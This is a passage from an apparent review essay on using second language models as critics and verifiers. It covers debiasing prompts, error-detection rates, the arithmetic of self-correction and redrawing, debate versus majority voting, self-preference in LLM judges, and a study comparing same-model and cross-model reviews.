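Telling a model to avoid bias can make its answers worse. When Lyu and colleagues showed GPT-4o examples of biased and unbiased answers, its average score on the finance task fell from 61.5% to 24.5%. They suggest that the examples changed the prompt so much that the model stopped following the task.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that the same instruction can raise scores on tests of one bias and lower them on tests of another. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to think carefully, consider only objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate every option fairly. The average score rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on tests of framing, but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on tests of hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon. It also fell by 19.6 points for the disposition effect (selling winning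 shares too early and keeping losing ones) and by 16.6 points for mental accounting (treating money differently according to where it came from). Across all 30 biases of judgement, the instruction lowered the average score by 4.4 points.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the instruction interfered with useful rules of thumb in the models. Another explanation is possible because they counted an answer as accurate if it matched the one the model gave without the biasing detail. An instruction that made a model more cautious about everything would lower this score, even if the bias had not grown.

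A different instruction seemed to work much better against the tendency to choose the first option. When the researchers added a note that the options were in random order, a score for resistance to this bias rose by 40.5 points. But in their example, the prompt with the note also listed the options in a different order, so the note may not account for the whole gain.

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove biases by editing the models' internal activity. For each family of biases, they ran prompts that encouraged the bias and matched prompts that discouraged it, and took the average difference between the two sets of activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. If that difference is *v* and the activations at one layer are *h*, the edited activations are

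*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the edit. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. It cost Llama less than a point on 25 tests of other abilities, but cost Qwen 19.0 points when the target was biases of judgement. Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned direction did only 1.6% better. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from disturbing the model in general, and not from removing anything specific to the bias.

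General guidance on how to reason also has mixed effects. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), the basis for much of Herd's argument about metacognition, identified which sequences of mental steps went with correct answers on each type of problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into written advice, which the researchers put before the question. For a moral dilemma, for example, the advice was to identify the conflicting values, list possible resolutions, then work out where each would lead.

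Li and colleagues tried this on 15 models, with 50 problems of each type, half of which the model had previously got right and half wrong. The five most accurate models improved from 59.0% to 64.3% on average. The middle five hardly changed, and the weakest five lost 3.6 points. DeepScaleR-1.5B lost the most, at 13.1 points. The researchers think weak models can't follow a plan and solve a problem at the same time, because following the plan is itself demanding.

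The strongest group's largest gain was 18.8 points on dilemmas, which have no established right answer. GPT-4.1 graded those answers by comparing them with a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the advice. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the advice making answers more like Claude's. On logic problems, the same group lost 4.0 points.

A narrower instruction did less harm but reduced bias only slightly. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, to try to weaken anchoring. The average anchoring score fell by 0.015, about a tenth of its usual 0.163. It fell on all five test questions and in five of the seven models. With so few questions, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 18 if the instruction did nothing (*p* = .057). The instruction is easy enough to add that it is worth testing on more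 questions, but even if the effect is real, about nine-tenths of the anchoring remains.

### What debiasing does for people

Training people to avoid biases has a longer record, and some of the best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. Three measures improved the forecasts: training in probabilistic reasoning (including advice on avoiding biases), putting forecasters into teams, and grouping the best performers together. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) examined how each measure worked.

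Their method separates useful variation from useless variation. Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Those answers vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects information. If the forecaster mistakes a toss of some unrelated coin for the first toss, the answers vary just as much but have nothing to do with the outcome, so the variation is noise. A forecaster who sees no toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will always say 36% instead of 25%, which is bias.

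Real events don't come with known odds, so the researchers represent each event by a hidden quantity *Z\**, which sums up all the evidence for and against it. The event happens if *Z\** is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is *Z*₀. The three components are then

- bias = average of *Z*₀ − average of *Z\**
- information = covariance of *Z*₀ and *Z\**
- noise = variance of *Z*₀ − covariance of *Z*₀ and *Z\**

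Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. With forecasts of many events, the researchers could estimate all three components for a treated group and a control group, and work out which components accounted for the difference in accuracy.

All three measures worked mainly by reducing noise, including the training meant to reduce bias. The blog Commoncog quotes Satopää on an earlier version of the analysis, in which only teamwork reduced bias. If that is right, little or none of the training's benefit came from reducing bias, as its designers intended. The training also helped only modestly overall. In a summary of the published paper, Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* describes training's effect on noise as small and teamwork's as large.

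The same could be true of language models. A prompt or critic that targets bias may improve accuracy by making the model more consistent, in which case averaging several answers might work as well. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and drew more information from the crowd.

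*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies this analysis to versions of a language model trained to forecast, each with a different scoring rule as its reward. The version trained on the Brier score, a common rule that takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), improved mostly by using more information. A version trained on a logarithmic rule owed a comparatively large part of its improvement to lower noise, and one trained on the Beta(2,8) rule showed the largest reduction in bias. Two other versions became noisier, which cancelled some of their other gains. Training can evidently reduce a forecaster's bias without a critic, though the results for the Beta rules depended on how the researchers ran the evaluation.

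### Did any of these tests use a separate critic?

Direct evidence on the proposal is thin because none of the experiments on language models had a second model read the generator's answer and report a bias in it. Jhaveri and colleagues and the forecasting researchers changed the prompt or the training. Lyu and colleagues had each model clean its own prompt before it answered. Huang and colleagues and Kraishan added instructions. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write advice without access to any of the answers.

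The debate in Lyu and colleagues' experiment came closest to using a second model to check outputs. Three agents each answered the question, then revised their answers after reading the others'. For GPT-4o on the finance task, this did no better than asking once. All three agents had been given the same planted sentences. Rewriting the question first worked far better, perhaps because it removed most of those sentences before the final model answered. This suggests having the critic clean the question and giving the generator only the cleaned version, though the critic may also remove relevant facts.

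Errors are harder to catch for a critic that sees only the finished answer, because a model's faulty reasoning shows few outward signs of error. Li and colleagues scored the logical coherence of written and spoken reasoning from 0 to 2. People scored 0.79 lower when they got a problem wrong than when they got it right, and they expressed slightly more doubt about their own ability. For models, the difference in coherence was only 0.18. A critic that looks for muddled or hesitant reasoning will therefore miss many of a model's mistakes, so it has to check the content of the argument.

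## When does a critic's review improve an answer?

To improve an answer, the critic has to spot a flaw and find where the reasoning went wrong, and the generator has to fix the mistake or produce a better answer. Answers that were already right also have to stay right after the review. Each step can fail separately.

### Finding the error

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested error detection on problems that were difficult for the best models of the time. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads, most of which ask for a proof. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a necessary justification or relied on an earlier mistake. A solution counted as right only if every step was right, and 42 of the 200 solutions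 met that standard.

The researchers asked 29 models to judge the steps, and counted a solution as rejected if the critic marked any step as wrong. In a separate test, they asked each critic directly for the first wrong step. The table shows seven of the critics. Its last column can be calculated from the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the numbers of right and wrong solutions.

| Critic | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | First error located, in wrong solutions | Right solutions among those accepted |
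|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 14% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 19% | 53% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 12% | 49% | 54% |
| o3 | 76% | 10% | 47% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 2% | 26% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 2% | 12% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 2% | 1% | 24% |

Without a critic, 21% of the solutions were right, so GPT-5's approval was informative and Llama's was almost uninformative. The weak critics were too lenient. For example, Seed-OSS-36B, a medium-sized model, approved a step in which Gemini proved a claim for one input and then assumed it held for all inputs. Models that are better at solving such problems were generally better critics, and Pandit and colleagues suspect that a critic needs some ability to solve a problem before it can check a solution.

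Locating the error was harder than detecting it. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the wrong solutions, but named the correct first error in only 63% of them. A critic can therefore reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason, and a generator that trusts the critique will then revise a step that was fine. Strong critics did better when they judged every step in turn and the first step they rejected was taken as the location of the error. The average of GPT-5's scores on right and wrong solutions rose from 70.6% to 76.7%, and Gemini's from 52.5% to 66.1%. This average rose for most weaker critics too, but many of them did worse on a second score, which penalises a large gap between a critic's scores on right and wrong solutions. Longer reasoning also improved the verdicts of the three models tested, but taking a vote among up to sixteen quick verdicts from one of them, gpt-oss-20B, barely helped.

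A critic's catch rate also depends on which model made the errors. When the three models that wrote the solutions acted as critics, all of them caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. Claude was the weakest of the three at the problems, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. A critic that works well today may therefore not catch the same share of errors after an upgrade to the generator.

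On most problems, each of the three models was more accurate at judging the steps in its own solution than at writing them. A critic that accepted every step would score the same as the share of steps that were correct, so a higher score means that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

### Repairing it

Early work on critics left the final judgement to people. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, which helped human readers find more flaws. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) reviewed computer code. It caught bugs that human reviewers missed, but it also reported bugs that weren't there, so a person had to work out which were real.

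In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues asked models to review and revise their own reasoning without outside feedback. The answers often got worse.

A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. The critic described earlier, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, rejects 18 of 30 wrong answers and 7 of 70 right ones. If the generator then repairs 6 of the 18 and spoils 2 of the 7, accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. In general, if the generator repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers sent back to it and damages a share *d* of the right ones, one round of review changes accuracy by

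(1 − *p*)*cr* − *pad*

where *p* is the generator's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. The change is positive only while *p* is below

*p*\* = *cr* / (*cr* + *ad*)

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for models that revise their answers after reading each other's. In the example, *p*\* is 87.5%. With the same critic and revision habits, the accuracy of a generator that is right 95% of the time would fall to about 93%, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. Reviews are most likely to do harm on easy questions, where a model is usually right the first time.

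Since 2023, developers have trained reasoning models that often recheck their steps before they answer, and results on unaided revision have become more favourable. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), several rounds of revision substantially beat a single answer, even when each model worked alone. But a control condition that used noise also beat the single answer, so the extra rounds may have helped more than any review during them.

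To study which errors large reasoning models can recover from, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an arithmetic mistake in the reasoning of four small and medium-sized open models and let them continue. In one case, the planted claim that 3 + 4 = 6 led the written reasoning to $20, but the model still gave the correct final answer, $18. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently like this on 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems, and wrote out a correction on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B more often corrected itself openly. Silent recovery also occurred on newly written problems, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers.

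The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. The smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the school problems, and gave the right final answer on only about one in nine of those. An inserted error may be easier for a model to notice because it contradicts what the model would otherwise have written, while its own mistake looks plausible to it, at least in that attempt. Tests that use inserted errors may therefore overstate how well critics will do in practice.

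Some mistakes may also be harder for a model to catch on review than others. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their answers were correct. The study measured the chance that a right answer would get a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On hard science questions, a score based on the average probability of the answer's words gave 0.56 for Qwen-7B, and asking the model to check its answer raised this to 0.89. On questions about common misconceptions, checking raised it only from 0.59 to 0.67, and lowered it for three of the other four models, though one of these improved slightly with a differently worded prompt. TinyLlama dropped to 0.36, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. The pattern fits the idea that a model can catch a slip of reasoning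 on a second look but will repeat a false belief, though Phalod warns that two sets of questions can't separate types of error cleanly.

### Drawing a new answer

A pipeline can avoid the risks of repair by discarding rejected answers. Each time the verifier rejects an answer, the generator starts again from the original question, until the verifier accepts one.

On each attempt, there are three possible outcomes. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability *p*(1 − *a*), accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), or rejects the answer, with some probability *R*. The chance of ending with a right answer is the chance of getting one on the first attempt, plus the chance of a rejection followed by a right answer, and so on:

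*p*(1 − *a*)(1 + *R* + *R*² + …) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *R*)

Since 1 − *R* is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, whether right or wrong, this gives

final accuracy = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

By the formula, a verifier with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a catch rate of 70% raises accuracy from 60% to 82% on easier problems, but only from 10% to 25% on hard ones. In both cases, it multiplies the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *c*), which is 3 here. Tripling odds of 6 to 4 gives 18 to 4, while tripling odds of 1 to 9 gives only 3 to 9. To reach 90% on the hard problems with the same false-alarm rate, the verifier would need a catch rate of almost 99%.

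The formula assumes that draws and verdicts are independent. Every new attempt must have the same chance *p* of being right, and a verifier's mistake on one attempt must not make the same mistake more likely on the next. Real models often break both conditions. Suppose a generator is 60% accurate because it always answers 60% of the questions correctly and, on each of the others, always repeats the same wrong answer. Drawing again then returns that wrong answer until the verifier happens to accept it, and final accuracy stays at 60%. The pipeline can still gain something by stopping after a few rejections and telling the user that no answer passed the verifier.

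A better generator's errors can also be harder to catch, as in Pandit and colleagues' test, which reduces the benefit of upgrading the generator. Suppose an upgrade raises the generator's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but the catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. The pipeline's accuracy then falls from 82% to 78%.

### How much easier is judging than answering?

The generation–verification gap describes how much a model can gain by filtering answers in this way. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator *f* and a verifier *g* as

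gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û_g*)]) − *J*(*f*)

Here *J*(*f*) is the average score of the generator's answers. The verifier gives each answer a score *û_g*, and the function *w* turns this score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is then the average score of the accepted answers, and the gap is how much that average exceeds *J*(*f*). On a single question, the gap equals the final accuracy in the accept-or-redraw formula minus *p*, which is 22 points in the easier example above and 15 in the harder one.

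Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the distance between the starting score and a perfect score. This gap is 55% in the easier example and 17% in the harder one.

They measured the gap in several families of models by having each one produce 128 answers per question and judge them itself. On sudoku puzzles with a four-by-four grid, Qwen2-72B solved 8.8%, but the answers it accepted were right 17 percentage points more often. A wide gap is natural in sudoku because finding a solution may take a long search, while checking one only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and block. The smaller Qwen2 models still gained nothing on these puzzles, which suggests that a task that is easy to check in principle can be too hard for a particular model to check.

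On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, no Qwen2 model gained a full point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the relevant fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little information.

That explanation needs some qualification. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed as they saw the fact more often. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers much sooner than the ability to recognise them, so the gap reopened.

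Frontier models showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which differ in how much has been written about them. When little had been written about a number, the models could neither recall nor recognise it. When more had been written, they could recognise it but not recall it, and with more text still, they could do both. A verifier should therefore help with facts the generator can recognise but not recall. But Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models with false answers that someone else had supplied, and a model may find it harder to reject a false answer it has just generated.

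They also found a weakness in how models check facts that have changed. After further training on a new answer, the models stopped giving the old one but still accepted it as correct alongside the new one. A critic with this weakness would approve an answer that names a company's former chief executive, even if the critic would have named the current one.

### Voting with the same computation

An equal-compute comparison tests the pipeline against a simple alternative, usually a majority vote, that uses the same amount of computation. At 60% accuracy, the accept-or-redraw example needs about 1.5 answers and 1.5 verdicts on average. If a verdict takes as much computation as an answer, the total is equivalent to three answers. On a question with two options, a majority vote among three independent answers would be right 65% of the time, compared with 82% for the pipeline using a critic with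 those error rates.

Calls to a model aren't all the same size, however. A critic has to read the answer, and a generator that revises has to read both the answer and the critique. If a question and an answer are equally long, one answer, one critique and one revision use as many tokens as about 4.5 separate answers, rather than three. Reading tokens usually costs less than writing them, so the difference in cost depends on prices. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes recording six kinds of resource, including total tokens, money, time and the use of outside tools. Under his rule for comparisons, a pipeline can be credited with a gain only if it beats an alternative that used at least as many resources. A gain can be ruled out if an alternative did as well with no more resources.

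Most of the relevant tests concern debate, in which models revise their answers after reading each other's, so each model is both a generator and a critic. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the result of a debate among five copies of a model with a vote among the copies' initial answers, given before they read each other's. The vote used only answers from the debate's first round, so it took no more computation than the debate.

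| Average over seven tests | One answer | Best version of debate | Vote among first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate scored higher than a single answer but lower than the vote. For Qwen, the whole gap between debate and the vote came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and this version of debate scored 76%. Without that test, both scored about 73%, and debate was slightly ahead on medical questions. The results are therefore better evidence that debate added little beyond voting than that it does harm.

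Tests from 2026 mostly agree:

- In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate improved the answers of 23 small models by 3 to 7 points on three tests that left room for improvement. A vote among nine separate answers, which cost about as much, did as well on two of the tests and 2.3 points better on the third.
- In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons with equal budgets. Its advantage was largest when budgets were tight, because models in a debate spend part of their budget on reading, and nearly disappeared when budgets were generous.
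- In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate came out slightly ahead of voting on average, with many gains and losses that cancelled out.

*PACE* combines 474 comparisons from eight earlier studies, each between a system whose models communicate and either several sampled answers or a system with a matched budget. The communicating systems did no better in 74% of the comparisons, and scored 4.2 points lower on average. Of 123 apparent wins over a single answer, 53 disappeared when the systems were compared with a vote or another way of combining samples. Most of the studies set out to test such systems sceptically, so these percentages don't show how often communication helps in general.

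Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own experiment, with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 250 difficult questions. Debate scored 56.7%. A vote among sixteen separate answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens, although the difference in scores could be due to chance. When he replaced the messages in the debate with messages about unrelated questions, the score was still 55.0%. The models seem to have gained very little from each other's messages about the question.

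### Why debate alone may add nothing

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a model's belief as an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer, and the model answers by drawing one. Suppose five models each have an urn of ten balls, six of them marked with the right answer, so each model has a 60% chance of answering correctly. In a round of debate, every model sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, so nine of the fifteen balls now in each urn are right, and the chance of a right answer is still 60%.

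More generally, if an urn holds *S* balls and the model sees *n* answers that are right with the same probability *p*, its expected chance of answering correctly after the round is

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, and on average the two cancel out. This makes debate a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Voting benefits from several independent answers, which are already available before the debate begins. Debate makes the answers less independent because the models copy from each other. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, debate ended with all five models agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

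The result depends on the assumption that models count answers without judging them. If a model can tell a good argument from a bad one, right answers will spread more easily than wrong ones, and expected accuracy will rise. In Choi and colleagues' debates, the models' average accuracy stayed nearly flat, which fits the assumption. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, however, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong, so those models had some ability to judge. But that ability improved accuracy no more than producing extra answers instead would have.

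Choi and colleagues used the answer key to estimate how much better judgement would improve debate. Once a model gave the right answer, they stopped it from changing that answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average score was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote. Having models follow the majority view, which needs no answer key, raised debate's score to about the same level as the vote's, but not above it.

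A dedicated critic looks for errors and, unlike a debater, need not defend an answer of its own. But a more general argument in *PACE* applies to both. If every model has been given the same information, messages between them can't add information about the right answer. They can only help the models make better use of what they have, which more thinking or more attempts can also do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three ways around this limit: giving the models different evidence, checking the answers with an outside tool, or using models that make different mistakes.

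Models with different evidence can still do badly if they don't share it. In another of his tests, each of five models saw only some of the facts needed for a decision. After debating, the models got 18.2% of decisions right, which was better than a vote among models with the same partial views but worse than guessing among the four options. A single model that saw all the facts got 92.5% right. If the critic has a document that the generator lacks, it may therefore be better to give the generator the document.

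### Tasks without a reliable check

Voting works when answers are short enough that separate attempts can match exactly. No two attempts at a long program or a business plan will be identical, so a pipeline that produces several needs another way to choose between them, and a critic has a larger role.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that compares two attempts at a task and scores each on a 20-point scale. An ordinary verifier uses only the model's most likely score, which left 27% of comparisons tied on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. This verifier instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. With a finer scale, it scored the successful attempt higher in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%.

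One pair of attempts came from a task to speed up a database query. Both new queries ran faster than the original. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish so it could compare the results. In the other, it never compared them on the real database. The verifier detected this difference. With further refinements, the system scored 86.5% on Terminal-Bench. Perfect selection from all the attempts on the benchmark's public leaderboard would have scored 98.9%, so on almost every task some system had found a solution, and a better critic might have selected it.

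Terminal-Bench uses automatic tests to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A pipeline that can run such tests itself has a verifier that makes few mistakes, so repeated attempts can help even on hard problems. Much valuable work has no such tests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. As an early sign, they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents.

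A critic will probably have the same difficulty with such papers as the agents that wrote them. It can check the calculations, but it has no test for whether the question was worth asking or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Measuring the critic's performance is also slow. Even for olympiad proofs, which have agreed standards of correctness, Pandit and colleagues' experts took an average of 90 minutes to mark one solution and another 63 minutes to review the marking.

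## Does the critic need to be a different model?

The simplest critic is a second session of the model that wrote the answer. There are two reasons to expect a different model to do better. A model that has learned something false will probably still believe it when it checks its own answer, whereas another model may have learned the truth. Models may also be too lenient towards text that resembles their own. GitHub, for example, offers a code reviewer from a different model family than the model that wrote the code. (A family is a series of related models from one developer, such as Claude or GPT.)

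A different model won't help with a bias that both models have. In Kraishan's test, all seven models, from four families, anchored on the irrelevant number in the same direction. If a critic from another family reads the same question, it will probably anchor on that number too.

An outside critic usually starts without the generator's conversation, and it may also be a stronger or weaker model. If the answers improve after switching to an outside critic, the cause could be the fresh context, the extra ability or the difference between the models.

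### Do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers often deserve a high rating. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early tests for this reason. A model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right every time.

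*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer to a medical question. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did, even if its answers rarely came first. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The models also favoured answers from other members of their family about as much as their own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), self-preference persisted even with detailed marking criteria, and was stronger when the judge recognised an output as its own.

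*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a different result using a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so writing style could not affect the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the selections had no labels. But judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

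A critic's judgment therefore seems to depend both on how familiar the text is and on whether it is presented as the critic's own. Both influences are present when a model reviews an answer in the same conversation where it wrote it. Starting a fresh session and presenting the answer as someone else's removes the second influence and takes almost no extra work. However, a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. If the label just makes the critic harsher, its false-alarm rate will rise along with its catch rate.

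### Checking within and across families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a critic's relationship to the generator affects how much its verdicts help. The study used 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. For each pairing of generator and critic, it measured what is in effect the generation–verification gap.

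Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checks by others in the same family, and most from checks by models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose written solutions were more similar to their own.

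The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families of reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-critique. To find out why, Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The reasoning models were already checking their work as they wrote, so another check by the same model added little.

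Critics from other families may do better partly because they are stronger than the models they check. When Qwen3 checked other families' answers, two of the three families were clearly weaker than Qwen3 at the problems. A strong critic can judge a weak model's answers well without having different blind spots.

### Song's 900 reviews

Song Tae-Eun (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a fresh session of the model that wrote the text with critics from other developers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to Song's logs, it then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function, for a total of 150. Song tested ten kinds of review and ran each kind three times on every text, for a total of 900 sessions.

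The score for each review combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the critic's reports that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that it finds. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a critic reports ten problems and three of them match planted errors, its precision is 30%. If the text contains five planted errors, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is 40%. A critic can't get a high F1 by reporting everything, which lowers its precision, or by reporting only the most obvious error, which lowers its recall.

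| Critic | What it saw | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Text and original request | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
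| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text and original request | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text and original request | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text and original request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

GPT-5.4, the best outside critic, scored 3.7 points higher than Claude did in a fresh session where it saw only the text. The difference was not statistically significant, although that doesn't prove the two are equally good. Only one kind of review differed significantly from the fresh session. Claude did worse when Song asked it to look again for anything it had missed in a text it had already reviewed.

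A fresh context had no clear effect either. Claude scored 1.5 points higher in a fresh session than in the original conversation, but the difference could be chance, and the fresh session also left out the request. When a fresh session included the request, Claude scored lower than in the original conversation.

A weak outside critic gave no advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap and fast model, scored below the fresh Claude session whether or not Gemini was given the request. Its reports were the most precise, but it found only a fifth to a quarter of the errors.

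### Two reviews are better than one

The outside critic looked more useful when Song combined reviews. In the first round, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%

Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 errors (42.7%), which was 14 points below the mixed pair, a statistically significant difference. But on the 29 texts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. This 4.1-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). The mixed pair may therefore have beaten two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was a better critic than Claude, and not because it was a different model.

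Some evidence suggests that different models notice different errors. When two sessions of the same model looked for errors, both found 52 to 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37 to 46% when Claude was paired with an outside model. But Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. They found 85 between them in the first round, and would have found about 96 if they had found errors independently. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third critic raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

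The best critic may depend on the material. On code, the fresh Claude session scored 40.7%, higher than every outside critic. On tutorials, all six kinds of outside review beat all four kinds of Claude review. GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% there, and the fresh Claude session scored 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Outside critics also make mistakes. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false reports to gaps in the critic's knowledge. In 136 of these, the critic flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A generator that acts on such a report may remove a correct reference to software newer than the critic's training data.

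### What Song's experiment leaves open

Song planted the errors, and Phan and colleagues' work on inserted mistakes suggests that models may notice these more easily than mistakes they make naturally. That could make Claude look better at checking its own work than it is. Such a test may also include few errors that come from the generator's own false beliefs, which are the errors a different critic should help most with.

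The scoring is also rough. A program matched reports to planted errors by location and keywords, and no one checked its decisions by hand. It counted reports of real but unplanted flaws as false. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first round were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

The Claude reviews came from earlier work, and Song could not check them against the model's raw output. He excluded one set of 30 because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and he excluded 14 outside reviews that had failed. The fresh Claude sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors in the three rounds, and the headline comparison uses the first round, Claude's best. Across all rounds, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews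 found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

All the texts came from one generator, and Song tested only one outside model at each level of ability, so he could not separate the effect of a critic's ability from the effect of which model it was. He also matched the number of reviews but not the computation they used. When he repeated the analysis on older public data from another benchmark, the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more of the errors than two same-model reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

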